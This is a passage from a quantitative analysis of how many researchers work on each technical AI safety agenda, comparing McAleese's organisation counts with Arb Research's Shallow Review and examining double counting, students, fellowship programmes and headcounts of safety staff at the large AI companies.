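| Large language model safety | 15 | 87 | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 3 | 29 | 29 |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| Agent foundations | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 11 |
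| Interdisciplinary | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Seven smaller categories | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 69 | 649 | 604 |

The rows add up to 649, not the stated 645.

McAleese's top three categories by number of organisations are miscellaneous research, large language model safety and interpretability. By FTEs, they are miscellaneous research, interpretability and evaluations, although McAleese wrote that the top three were the same on both measures. The three evaluators (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research) average 33 FTEs, while the 15 groups in language model safety, many of them university labs, average about six.

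Ten of the 18 FTEs counted under agent foundations were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the table marks as closed to technical work in 2024. Excluding closed organisations therefore removes more than half of the agenda's people, so 18 is not a current figure.

Nearly a third of the active FTEs are in the miscellaneous category, so the table gives little information about what they do. McAleese describes the category as mostly empirical work that isn't purely about language models or that covers several areas, and gives scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) as examples. Scalable oversight has no category of its own, so readers can't tell from the table how many people work on it. The "large language model safety" category isn't much more informative, because it's defined by the kind of system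 people study and not by their approach. Together the two categories hold 45% of the active FTEs.

The single label is least accurate for large organisations. All 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, but Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, including separate ones for interpretability, control, alignment evaluations, stress-testing and the character of its models. Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team, but all 30 of its FTEs are listed under miscellaneous. All 50 at the AI Security Institute are listed under evaluations, although some of its staff work on control and others on mathematical guarantees for safety methods.

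These labels can change the ranking. Without Anthropic, the interpretability total is 82, which is below the 100 for evaluations. Interpretability stays ahead only if more than 18 of Anthropic's 40 people work on it, or if enough of DeepMind's people do to make up the difference. The table doesn't show whether either is true. The 11 people counted under control are ten at Redwood Research and one at Luthien, which leaves out everyone who does control research at the AI companies or the AI Security Institute.

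The table would be better if it split each organisation's FTEs between categories. That would require 69 more sets of guesses, and the person making them has already described the headcounts as based on intuition.

### How the Shallow Review assigns people

Arb Research treats an agenda as a cluster of papers and people with similar methods or aims, or sometimes just the same leaders and collaborators. Its team collected more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums, conferences and Twitter, sorted them first with language models and then by hand, and kept about 800. The team divided up the agendas and spent about two hours on each entry. They sent the draft to ten friends in the field, then asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best.

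This explains how the team found and sorted papers, but not how they arrived at a number of FTEs. They also give no probability that the true number falls within a given range. The last column of this table shows that the length of an entry's list of outputs doesn't predict its FTE range.

| Agenda | What the researchers do | FTEs | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained model | 100–200 | 33 |
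| Red-teaming | Attack current models to find out how they fail | 100+ | 57 |
| Capability evaluations | Test what a model is able to do | 100+ | 34 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors that block harmful outputs | 100+ | 6 |
| Synthetic data | Train models on AI-written examples and critiques | 50–150 | 8 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into separate, meaningful features | 50–100 | 44 |
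| Scheming evaluations | Test whether a model hides goals of its own | 30–60 | 7 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 | 17 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Have AI systems prove that their outputs meet a formal specification | 10–100 | 5 |
| Emergent misalignment | Study how training on one narrow bad behaviour spreads to others | 10–50 | 17 |
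| Control | Get useful work from models that may be trying to sabotage it | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Theory for multiple AIs | Apply game theory to groups of AI agents | 10 | 12 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalise explanations of what neural networks do | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | Develop a theory of the concepts that different minds share | 1–10 | 10 |
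| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means to align them | 3 | 6 |

The learning-theoretic agenda has three people and six outputs in the list, while guaranteed-safe AI has at least ten people and five outputs. Since the ranges don't follow the number of outputs, they probably reflect what the team knew about the people and groups involved. Two hours is not long for that, and it led to some errors. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that three paper titles in the company's entry didn't exist, although the links led to real work under other names. The team has since corrected the entry, which gives AE Studio 15 FTEs.

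Relying on public information affects the counts for some agendas more than others, because a company team that builds safeguards and publishes little is harder to find than an independent theorist who posts everything online. This may be why several agendas with many company researchers have only a lower limit, such as "100+".

The full list has 74 agendas, of which 63 have a figure of their own. Another six are kinds of iterative alignment, which means training a model repeatedly until its outputs improve. They share one figure of more than 500 "in some sense". The remaining five have no figure at all:

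- debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right
- agent foundations
- assistance games, which model how an AI system learns what a person wants
- character training
- model specifications and constitutions, which set out in writing how a model should behave

An agenda with a gap can still have people working on it. The entry for debate lists researchers at Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, and the entry for agent foundations lists eight people by name. But anyone who adds up the list or charts it will count all five agendas as zero.

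### What can a range of 10 to 100 rank?

One agenda is certainly larger than another only if its lowest figure is above the other's highest. Chain-of-thought monitoring, at 10 to 100, is larger than the learning-theoretic agenda, at 3. It may or may not be larger than control (5 to 50), scheming evaluations (30 to 60) or sparse coding (50 to 100). The range for chain-of-thought monitoring overlaps with 40 of the other 62 figures, not counting those that only touch at the ends.

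Taking the middle of each range doesn't solve the problem, because there are two reasonable ways to find the middle. The ordinary midpoint is 55 for chain-of-thought monitoring and 45 for scheming evaluations. The geometric mean, which Hilton used for similarly uncertain estimates, reverses the order:

- chain-of-thought monitoring: √(10 × 100) ≈ 32
- scheming evaluations: √(30 × 60) ≈ 42

Unless someone has better evidence, the two agendas have no known order.

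Some of the ranges could be narrower. For control, the range is 5 to 50, and the lower end looks too low. Arb Research names five organisations for this agenda: Redwood Research, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. McAleese estimated that Redwood alone had ten researchers. The total could be five only if half of them worked on something else and nobody at the other four organisations worked on control.

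### Corrections from insiders

Researchers have corrected a few entries for their own agendas, which gives a small test of the figures. The 2024 edition at first listed 1 to 10 FTEs for Dovetail, a group run by Alex Altair that tries to define ideas such as "agency" mathematically. Altair replied that he would call it 2, averaged over the year, and the entry was changed.

Causal foundations uses models of cause and effect to study agents. In 2023, someone who worked on the agenda estimated that it had 4 to 8 full-time people, depending on how one counted the "small-to-medium slices of time" that PhD students gave to it. Gavin Leech included this estimate in the 2023 edition, which he wrote.

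Altair's figure of 2 fell inside the published range of 1 to 10, but so would the figure for any group with a handful of people, and the upper end was five times too high. Later editions don't always keep the corrections. The 2024 edition listed 1 to 10 FTEs for the causal research, which is vaguer than the insider's figure from the year before. The 2025 edition put Dovetail's work under the general entry for agent foundations, which has no figure, so it omits Altair's 2 as well.

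Insiders also found mistakes in the list itself. The 2023 edition included Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts in the hope of building something similar into AI, but the first version of the next edition omitted him. Another reader noticed that the 2024 spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, once under its full name and once under its initials.

A count can also list the right person under the wrong agenda. In a comment on the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one researcher objected that his work was about understanding optimisation and didn't belong to the project it was listed under. He had cut his hours at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to do this work. An outsider could easily have missed both his agenda and his change in hours, and an accurate count of people per agenda needs both.

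All of these corrections concern small groups, where one person knows everybody involved. Nobody knows everyone working on reverse engineering, whose 100 to 200 FTEs are spread across several companies, nonprofits and universities. The largest figures, which affect the overall picture most, have therefore been checked the least.

### From 2023 to 2025

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from about 2022, listed who was working on what before the first Shallow Review. It gave rough team sizes, such as 4 to 6 people for shard theory, which explains an agent's values as a collection of separate influences formed in training. The Shallow Review has since appeared three times, and several agendas appear in all or most of its editions.

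| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability, later reverse engineering | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5? and 1?? (two entries) | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
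| Iterative alignment | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | more than 500 |

The question marks are Leech's and mark the numbers he doubted. He mostly gave single numbers in 2023, while the later editions mostly give ranges, so some of the apparent change is only a change in notation. For example, natural abstractions went from "2?" to "1–10", but both could describe the same two or three people.

The definition of the interpretability row changed each time, so its apparent steady growth may partly reflect those changes. The 2023 figure covered attempts to completely reconstruct a model's algorithms. The 2024 entry was a catch-all that also included less ambitious work, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warns that it overlaps heavily with the other interpretability entries. By 2025 there were 14 interpretability entries, one of which was reverse engineering.

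The 2024 estimate of 9 FTEs for control was essentially Redwood's team, since the entry named no other organisation. The 2025 entry covered five organisations, and its range was wide enough to allow for anything from a fall of almost half to a fivefold increase. Control research spread to more organisations in that time, but the list of names is better evidence of this than the FTE estimates are.

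Sparse coding is the only row in which the 2024 and 2025 ranges don't overlap, except at 50. This may not mean the agenda really grew, because during the year Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results from sparse autoencoders, the main tool for this work, and said it was giving them lower priority. Research takes months to appear as papers, so a list based on a year of publications can show an agenda at its largest after some of its researchers have moved on.

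When an agenda drops off the list, the people who worked on it may still be in the field. Shard theory had 4 FTEs in 2023 and 1 to 10 in 2024, but no entry in 2025. Alex Turner, one of its founders, and Alex Cloud, who had joined the work by 2024, both appear in the 2025 edition under inoculation prompting, a method that tells a model to misbehave mildly during training so that the bad behaviour doesn't spread.

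The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the latest increase to both growth in the field and a more thorough search. Both causes also affect the FTE figures, and the three editions provide no way to separate them.

There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. The last two came out on 29 December 2024 and 17 December 2025, so it isn't late. However, the authors have said they are thinking of replacing the yearly post with a continuously updated list.

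### Could a survey do better?

The direct way to find out what researchers work on is to ask them how they divide their time among agendas. This would avoid both giving each person a single label and counting people more than once if they appear under several agendas, because each person's shares of time would have to add up to 100%.

AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers in 2024. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the survey among the company's outputs, but gives no sample size or response rate and doesn't cite it for any agenda's FTEs. No published survey appears to divide the whole field's working time by agenda.

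Even a good survey would leave a lot of uncertainty about individual agendas. If 100 researchers, chosen at random from McAleese's 604 FTEs, named their main agenda and ten named the same one, the best estimate for that agenda would be 60 people, with a 95% interval of about 30 to 90. That interval is narrower than 10 to 100, but it applies only to an agenda with a tenth of the field. An agenda with three people might not appear in the sample.

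A random sample would also require a list of everyone in the field. An open invitation on a forum would not produce one, because people who post on LessWrong would be more likely to see it and answer, and they are more likely than company engineers to work on agent foundations. Nobody could calculate a response rate or correct for this difference without knowing how many people saw the invitation.

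### Which orderings hold in both breakdowns?

The two breakdowns agree fairly well on agendas that have their own small organisation. McAleese counts 2 FTEs at CORAL, the group behind the learning-theoretic agenda, and Arb Research gives the agenda 3. McAleese lists 4 FTEs at the Alignment Research Center, and the Shallow Review lists 1 to 10 for the center's work on heuristic explanations. For Byrnes, McAleese lists 1 FTE and the Shallow Review lists 1 to 5.

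The two counts disagree where researchers are spread across large organisations. For chain-of-thought monitoring, McAleese counts 4 FTEs, all at a group called Geodesic, while the Shallow Review lists 10 to 100. For provably safe AI, McAleese counts one person at ARIA, a British government research funder, while the Shallow Review lists 10 to 100 for guaranteed-safe AI. The higher figures are more believable in both cases, because the Shallow Review's entry for chain-of-thought monitoring includes researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind whom McAleese had to put under other labels, and because a funder's own staff account for only a small part of the research it funds.

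Some rankings hold despite these uncertainties. More people work on interpretability than on theory, including agent foundations. Counting only active organisations, McAleese has 122 FTEs for interpretability and 12 for theory. The Shallow Review lists at least 100 people for reverse engineering alone, while the upper ends of its eight theory figures add up to 73, or fewer if anyone is counted under more than one agenda. It gives no figure for agent foundations, but closing the gap would take at least 27 people not already counted under theory, and McAleese found 8 in agent foundations.

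Both the Shallow Review and McAleese also count more FTEs in evaluations than in theory. The Shallow Review lists more than 100 each for red-teaming and capability evaluations, and McAleese's evaluations category has 100.

Interpretability is also larger than control. The Shallow Review lists at most 50 people on control and at least 100 on reverse engineering. In McAleese's table, moving all 40 people at Anthropic from interpretability to control would still leave interpretability larger, with 82 people to control's 51. Multi-agent research is also smaller than interpretability, with 11 FTEs in McAleese's table and at most 65 across its six entries in the Shallow Review.

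Whether interpretability or evaluations is larger depends on how the work is classified. McAleese counts 22 more people in interpretability, but that gap is smaller than the number of Anthropic staff whose research area is uncertain. The Shallow Review counts red-teaming as a kind of evaluation, while McAleese puts much of the work on jailbreaks under miscellaneous or AI security. Counting that work as evaluations would raise his total for evaluations.

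McAleese's table and the Shallow Review rank one pair of agendas in opposite orders. The learning-theoretic agenda is larger than provably safe AI by 2 to 1 in the table, but in the Shallow Review, guaranteed-safe AI has at least three times as many people as the learning-theoretic agenda.

The estimates differ most on iterative alignment. It is by far the largest agenda in the Shallow Review, with more than 500 FTEs, which could be nearly as many as McAleese's active total. Most of these people work on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. McAleese's table can't include many of them, because it has only 90 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined.

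## How are overlaps, students and part-time researchers handled?

Adding up the Shallow Review's figures counts many researchers more than once, because one person can appear under several agendas. Counts by organisation also overlap, since an organisation can appear in two rows of a table and a person can belong to two organisations. Anyone counting must also decide how much of an FTE to assign to each student, fellow and part-time staff member.

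### One organisation in two rows

Repeated organisations are the easiest overlap to find, since sorting a table by name brings most of them together. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader who noticed this wondered whether one row was the core team and the other the volunteers at its hackathons, but McAleese answered that it was a mistake. Deleting a row wasn't enough to fix it, because the table didn't show which number was right. McAleese merged the two into a row of 30, which gives an active total of 604. The total would have been 584 with only the row of 10, or 614 with only the row of 40.

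An organisation can also legitimately have two rows if its staff are split between the technical and non-technical tables. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has 5 FTEs in the technical table and 20 in the non-technical one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety and the AI Security Institute are split in the same way. These splits cause no double counting in McAleese's combined total of 1,100 as long as nobody's time is in both tables.

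### One person at two organisations

Overlaps between organisations are harder to find because a table of totals doesn't list names. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 table checked eight of that year's leading Alignment Forum authors and found that four or five had been counted twice, once as forum authors and once under their employers. Paul Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind and the pseudonymous janus at Conjecture, and all four organisations had their own rows in the table.

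The share among all the forum's authors was probably lower, because people with a research job are likely to post more than those without one. McAleese then looked up every author by hand. This was feasible for one row of a 22-row table, but a full check would need a list of names for every organisation.

The non-technical table had a similar case. The Leverhulme Centre's page for relevant work listed five people, and a commenter pointed out that one of them was already counted under the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also in Cambridge. That person is a fifth of the Leverhulme row but makes little difference to a total of several hundred.

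In the 2025 table, the rows most likely to overlap with others are those for training programmes and shared workplaces:

| Row | What it is | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research | Research sprints and a fellowship | 30 |
| MATS | Research fellowship | 20 |
| Constellation | Workplace and programmes in Berkeley | 18 |
| London Initiative for AI Safety | Workplace and programmes in London | 10 |
| PIBBSS | Fellowship, mostly for people with a research background | 5 |

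Together they have 83 FTEs, or 14% of the active total. If half of that time were already counted in other organisations' rows, the total of 604 would fall by about 42, or 7%. That error would be smaller than the likely error from guessing each organisation's staff size.

MATS's analysis of its alumni puts each cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Most mentors have jobs elsewhere and should already be counted under their employers, so a count of everyone in the programme would count them twice. Fellows could also be counted twice, because those who work with the Alignment Research Center do so from the center's offices, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. McAleese gives the center 4 FTEs, so including two or three fellows in its staff count would raise that figure substantially.

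Some people also take part in more than one programme. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 had done both. Thirteen people had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme.

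The true share is probably higher. Clay thought people were much less likely to mention the less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. His IAPS list must also be missing some people who did more than one fellowship. He found nine moves between GovAI and IAPS, two governance programmes, but only four of the 12 IAPS alumni in his data had done another fellowship.

Some researchers would appear on several organisations' lists. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, the list for a fellowship in Cambridge, includes a researcher who had already completed two other technical fellowships, MATS and LASR, and who also teaches courses for BlueDot Impact. Anyone who merged the four organisations' lists without checking for duplicate names would count him four times.

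Counting the same person at two programmes inflates a headcount, but it can be correct in FTEs. Suppose somebody spends 12.5 hours a week on a 13-week SPAR project in spring and then does ten full-time weeks at MATS in autumn. The programmes' headcounts add up to two people instead of one. In FTEs, the total is 0.08 + 0.19 = 0.27, which is correct because the person did both pieces of work. FTEs add up correctly as long as the estimator measures the time worked at each place instead of rounding each up to a whole person.

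### One person under several agendas

The Shallow Review's ranges for 2025 overlap much more. Adding up the ranges for the 63 agendas that have their own figure gives 1,142 to 2,872 FTEs, counting each "100+" as exactly 100.

| Section of the review | Agendas with a figure | Sum of lower ends | Sum of upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 384 | 934 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 361 | 690 |
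| Understanding and controlling current models' behaviour | 16 | 311 | 915 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 40 | 65 |
| Using AI to do alignment work | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Theory | 8 | 14 | 73 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 12 | 115 |
| Total | 63 | 1,142 | 2,872 |

The sum doesn't give a range for the size of the field. The 2,872 isn't an upper limit, because three of the entries have no upper limit. The sum also omits iterative alignment, which would add more than 500, and the five agendas with no estimate. These gaps make the sum too low and double counting makes it too high, but the size of each error is unknown, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

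Arb Research lists Jacob Steinhardt, for example, under at least five agendas, including extracting latent knowledge (finding out what a model "believes" from its internal activity) and using AI systems to explain other AI systems. The entries for multi-agent theory and multi-agent tools share at least five names. Their figures of 10 and 10–15 people add up to at least 20, but because of the overlap, the two entries may describe fewer than 20 people.

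The clearest case is in interpretability, where "Pragmatic interpretability" and "Other interpretability" both have 30–60 FTEs and the names listed appear to be the same. The team may have copied a row without updating it, since the first entry has 3 outputs and the second has 19. If both figures describe one group of people, the sum falls to between 1,112 and 2,812. The names are also a poor guide to working time. Both entries include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, and neither is likely to work on interpretability full-time.

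The ranges probably make little allowance for all this, even though they are in FTEs. Someone who divides a week equally between two agendas should add half an FTE to each, but Arb Research doesn't describe splitting people's time this way, and its team had about two hours for an entire entry. It seems more likely that the team estimated how many people worked on each agenda and paid little attention to what else those people did.

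How much the sum overstates the field depends on how many agendas the average researcher appears under. If the average is two, the 63 figures describe about 570 to 1,440 people, and if it's three, about 380 to 960. McAleese's figure of 604 falls within both ranges, so we can't use it to determine which average is closer.

SPAR published both the total number of projects in its spring 2026 round and the number in each topic, which is rare. The round had more than 130 projects, but the counts for its seven topics add up to about 166. If the total was close to 130, the average project had about 1.3 topics. Overlap is probably greater among researchers in the Shallow Review, because its 74 agendas are much narrower than SPAR's topics.

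### Dividing one person's time

The remedy is to require that each person's shares add up to the time that person works. If a researcher works f FTEs in total and spends s₁ on the first agenda, s₂ on the second and so on, then:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ = f

An agenda's size is the sum of everyone's shares in it, so the sizes of all the agendas add up to the total FTEs in the field, even when people work on several.

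Consider three researchers. A and B work full-time, while C works half-time:

| Researcher | Interpretability | Evaluations | Control | Total FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

To get a number for each agenda, an estimator can count everyone as a full member of every agenda they work on, assign all of a person's time to their main agenda, or add up the shares of time people spend on each agenda.

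| Method | Interpretability | Evaluations | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Main agenda only | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Fractional shares | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Full membership gives a total of 7 from 2.5 FTEs of work and makes evaluations the largest agenda, because everyone does a little of it. Counting only each person's main agenda gives the right total but puts nobody in evaluations. Counting by working time makes the three agendas nearly equal. McAleese puts each organisation in a single category, which applies the main-agenda method to whole organisations, while the Shallow Review is probably closer to full membership. This is one reason the two can give different sizes for the same agenda even when they count the same people.

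The fractional method needs information that neither of them had. Researchers may not know exactly how they divide their time, and some work belongs to two agendas at once. Somebody who uses interpretability tools to test whether a model is scheming spends each hour on both interpretability and evaluations. The estimator can split that hour between the two agendas to make the formula work, but the split is only a convention. An estimator who wants to know how many people could review a paper on interpretability would do better to use full membership, even though the total across agendas is then meaningless.

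### Students and research groups

The main counts differ on whether to include students, who can do a great deal of research while still learning how. Hilton excludes people in training, whereas McAleese's 2022 count includes them. McAleese named the student Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo Research. A strict rule against students would have excluded Hobbhahn in 2022 and included him a year later, although he was doing safety research in both years.

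*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* goes further in including students. It counts 5 FTEs for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team as well as the 20 for MATS, and it lists whole university research groups, such as David Krueger's with 15 and David Bau's with 12. Fourteen university groups and centres have 125 FTEs in total. PhD students make up much of a typical group, but the table doesn't separate them from professors and postdoctoral researchers.

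These rows add up to 125 FTEs, and the two rows for students and fellows, MATS and Harvard, add another 25. Together they make up a quarter of the active total. Excluding everyone in training would remove the 25 and an unknown part of the 125, which could lower McAleese's 2025 total by anywhere from 4% to more than 20%.

PhD students are the hardest to classify, because a doctorate is both training and a research job. Hilton's wording leaves it unclear whether a fourth-year PhD student working on interpretability is still training for direct work or already doing it. Counting by output would include most such students, since PhD students write many of the field's papers, while counting by hours would include them only in part, because they also take courses and teach. An undergraduate who attends a student group once a week is much easier to classify. The table doesn't show whether Harvard's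 5 FTEs represent many such people or a few who do a lot.

### Part-time staff

Part-time employees are easier to count because they usually have agreed hours, but outsiders rarely know what those hours are. When commenters disagreed in 2022 about whether Epoch AI had about three FTEs or at least five, McAleese chose four and said he would count each part-time employee as roughly half a person. This rule is reasonable for a small organisation, because if actual hours range from a fifth to four fifths of full time, the errors in a group of three or four people will often partly cancel.

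The rule works badly for programmes in which everyone is part-time. SPAR's projects usually take 5 to 20 hours a week, or an eighth to a half of an FTE. Its autumn 2025 round had 309 participants on 80 projects, according to Kairos, which runs the programme. If those projects took the same hours, the participants did the work of 39 to 155 FTEs while the round lasted. Counting each participant as half a person would give 155, the top of that range.

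Adding up SPAR's participants by project could also count some people more than once because, according to an older SPAR page, they can join more than one project. The organisers only check whether a participant can manage the workload if it totals more than 30 hours a week.

### How much work do fellows do?

Fellowships have grown so much that how an estimator counts fellows can now affect the total more than any single organisation does. Kairos and Constellation estimated in 2026 that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. Both organisations run programmes, so they're well placed to make this estimate, but it is a forecast and covers policy as well as technical research.

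Taken as a headcount, it is three to four times McAleese's 604 technical FTEs. Most of these people do research for only a few months, though, so the comparison needs a conversion:

FTEs over a year = people × (weeks ÷ 52) × (hours per week ÷ 40)

If 2,250 fellows each worked full-time for 12 weeks, they would do 2,250 × 12/52 ≈ 519 FTEs of work. At ten hours a week, they would do a quarter of that, or about 130.

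Real programmes fall on both sides of this example. MATS's autumn 2026 programme (28 September to 4 December) and ERA's *Summer 2026 Fellowship* (6 July to 11 September) each lasted ten weeks. The MATS programme normally requires 40 hours a week, but MATS may reduce this to 20 for exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments. SPAR's spring round lasted nearly 13 weeks, but with the much shorter hours given above.

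SPAR could easily account for a large part of the 2,250. With as many participants per project as in autumn 2025, its 130 projects in spring 2026 would have had about 500 participants, and two rounds of that size would have about 1,000. If the other 1,250 fellows worked full-time for 10 to 12 weeks, the total would be 270 to 410 FTEs:

| Assumption about 2,250 fellows | FTEs over a year |
|---|---|
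| All full-time for 12 weeks | 519 |
| All at 10 hours a week for 12 weeks | 130 |
| 1,000 at SPAR's hours and 1,250 full-time for 10–12 weeks | 270–410 |
| The same mix, with two thirds doing technical work | 180–275 |

The last row roughly corrects for policy research. About 45 of the projects in SPAR's spring round, or a third, were in policy and governance. Another 11 were in biosecurity, so a technical share of two thirds may be too high for SPAR. Other programmes will have different proportions. MATS has tracks for policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, biosecurity, and founding new organisations, as well as its technical ones.

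The 2,250 places will include some people more than once. Kairos and Constellation describe the usual path for a researcher as BlueDot, then ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and a fast participant could complete two of those in a year. In Clay's data, 11.1% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards. Even if all of them had done so within the same year, the 2,250 places would correspond to about 2,000 people. The FTE figures in the table wouldn't change, because they measure time.

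The totals above leave out extensions, which may involve more research than the fellowships themselves. After the main programme, MATS fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied were accepted. A hundred fellows who work for ten weeks contribute 19 FTEs over a year. If 50 of them then continued full-time for six months, they would contribute another 25. Including extensions would raise the totals by an amount that depends on how many fellows apply.

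Any count that isn't an annual average also depends on the time of year. A MATS cohort of 120 is 120 full-time people during the programme and none afterwards, but it averages about 23 to 28 FTEs over the year. McAleese's figure of 20 is close to this single-cohort average, but it could also be an estimate of MATS's own staff, since the table doesn't show which people it covers. Similarly, ERA fellows would be included in a count made in July or August but not in December.

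### Where fellows go afterwards

A count for a given year should include research done during fellowships that year, and should list alumni who have since taken jobs under their employers. Programmes often report fellowship research and later jobs together, because good jobs for alumni are evidence that the training worked.

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 are working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of its alumni are at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research. McAleese's table has a row for each of these five, so adding MATS alumni to its total would count many of them twice.

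The 80% also can't be used to convert fellows into technical FTEs, because it includes security and doesn't show how many hours people work or whether their work is technical. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one alum who was a postdoc working on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time, another who was doing a project at AI Safety Camp (a further training programme), and others who had gone back to a PhD. An estimator could reasonably count each of these people as anything from zero to one FTE.

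A later MATS survey was voluntary, and its 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, according to its analysis. The categories also overlap. Of the 106 respondents in the table of results by cohort, about 95% are listed as working at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, so at least three quarters must be in both groups. The accompanying text gives a lower figure of 50 to 80% or more at AI safety nonprofits or companies. Such a survey can help MATS compare what alumni found useful, but it can't replace a list of where everyone works.

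Clay also estimated that about 80% of fellows from the nine programmes he studied were still in the field. He used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who counted, without a formal definition, and called the result directional. Several readers were surprised that it was so high. His data include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

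Applying 80% to this year's 2,250 fellows gives an implausible 1,800 who stay in the field, three times McAleese's entire technical count for 2025. Removing repeat participants and the third who may work on policy would still leave about 1,100. Unless existing organisations are hiring far faster than their staff pages suggest, most of these people can't be moving into full-time technical jobs at the organisations McAleese listed. Some will continue a degree, start another fellowship or work on safety part-time, and others will join employers that the organisational counts cover poorly, such as the large AI companies.

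## How many work inside the AI companies?

McAleese's September 2025 table lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These add up to 90, or 15% of the active total of 604. Some readers thought the entries were too low, and later figures for OpenAI are more than ten times higher.

When a reader asked why the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, McAleese said he had looked at the companies' research agendas and outputs. He included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and knew of only a few at those two companies. He accepted that he could be underestimating the two companies, because they had grown quickly. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more. A third, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, didn't see why the lists should include Google DeepMind but not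 Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and argued for including all four or none. The technical table does have rows for Anthropic and OpenAI, but not for xAI.

### The public figures

The highest figure comes from Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Olson made a "rough estimate" of the "safety-oriented roles" at the leading AI companies and wrote that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the number at about 373 full-time staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. According to Mentat, the column doesn't define a safety role or disclose how Olson counted. But Mentat also describes the column's figures as paywalled, so the summary is a weak source for what the column leaves out.

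OpenAI's figure has better support. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Zico Kolter said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board.

| Company | People | Date | Source | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | September 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams |
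| Google DeepMind | 30 | September 2025 | McAleese | The same |
| Google DeepMind | 30–50 | August 2024 | A member of the safety team | AGI alignment and frontier safety |
| OpenAI | 15 | September 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams |
| OpenAI | About 200 | May 2026 | Kolter, in The Verge | Safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy, investigations |
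| Meta | 5 | September 2025 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety and interpretability teams |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | 2026 | Mentat | "Safety team", not defined |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | About 373 | March 2026 | Olson, in Mentat | "Safety-oriented roles" |

Anthropic and Meta don't appear to have published a number of their own.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the counts. Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart for The Information, *OpenAI*, puts the company's workforce at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. Kolter's 200 would be 4.4% of that workforce, and McAleese's 15 would be 0.3%. These are shares of everyone OpenAI employs, not just its research staff, so they also depend on hiring elsewhere in the company. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost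 half.

### Google DeepMind's boundaries

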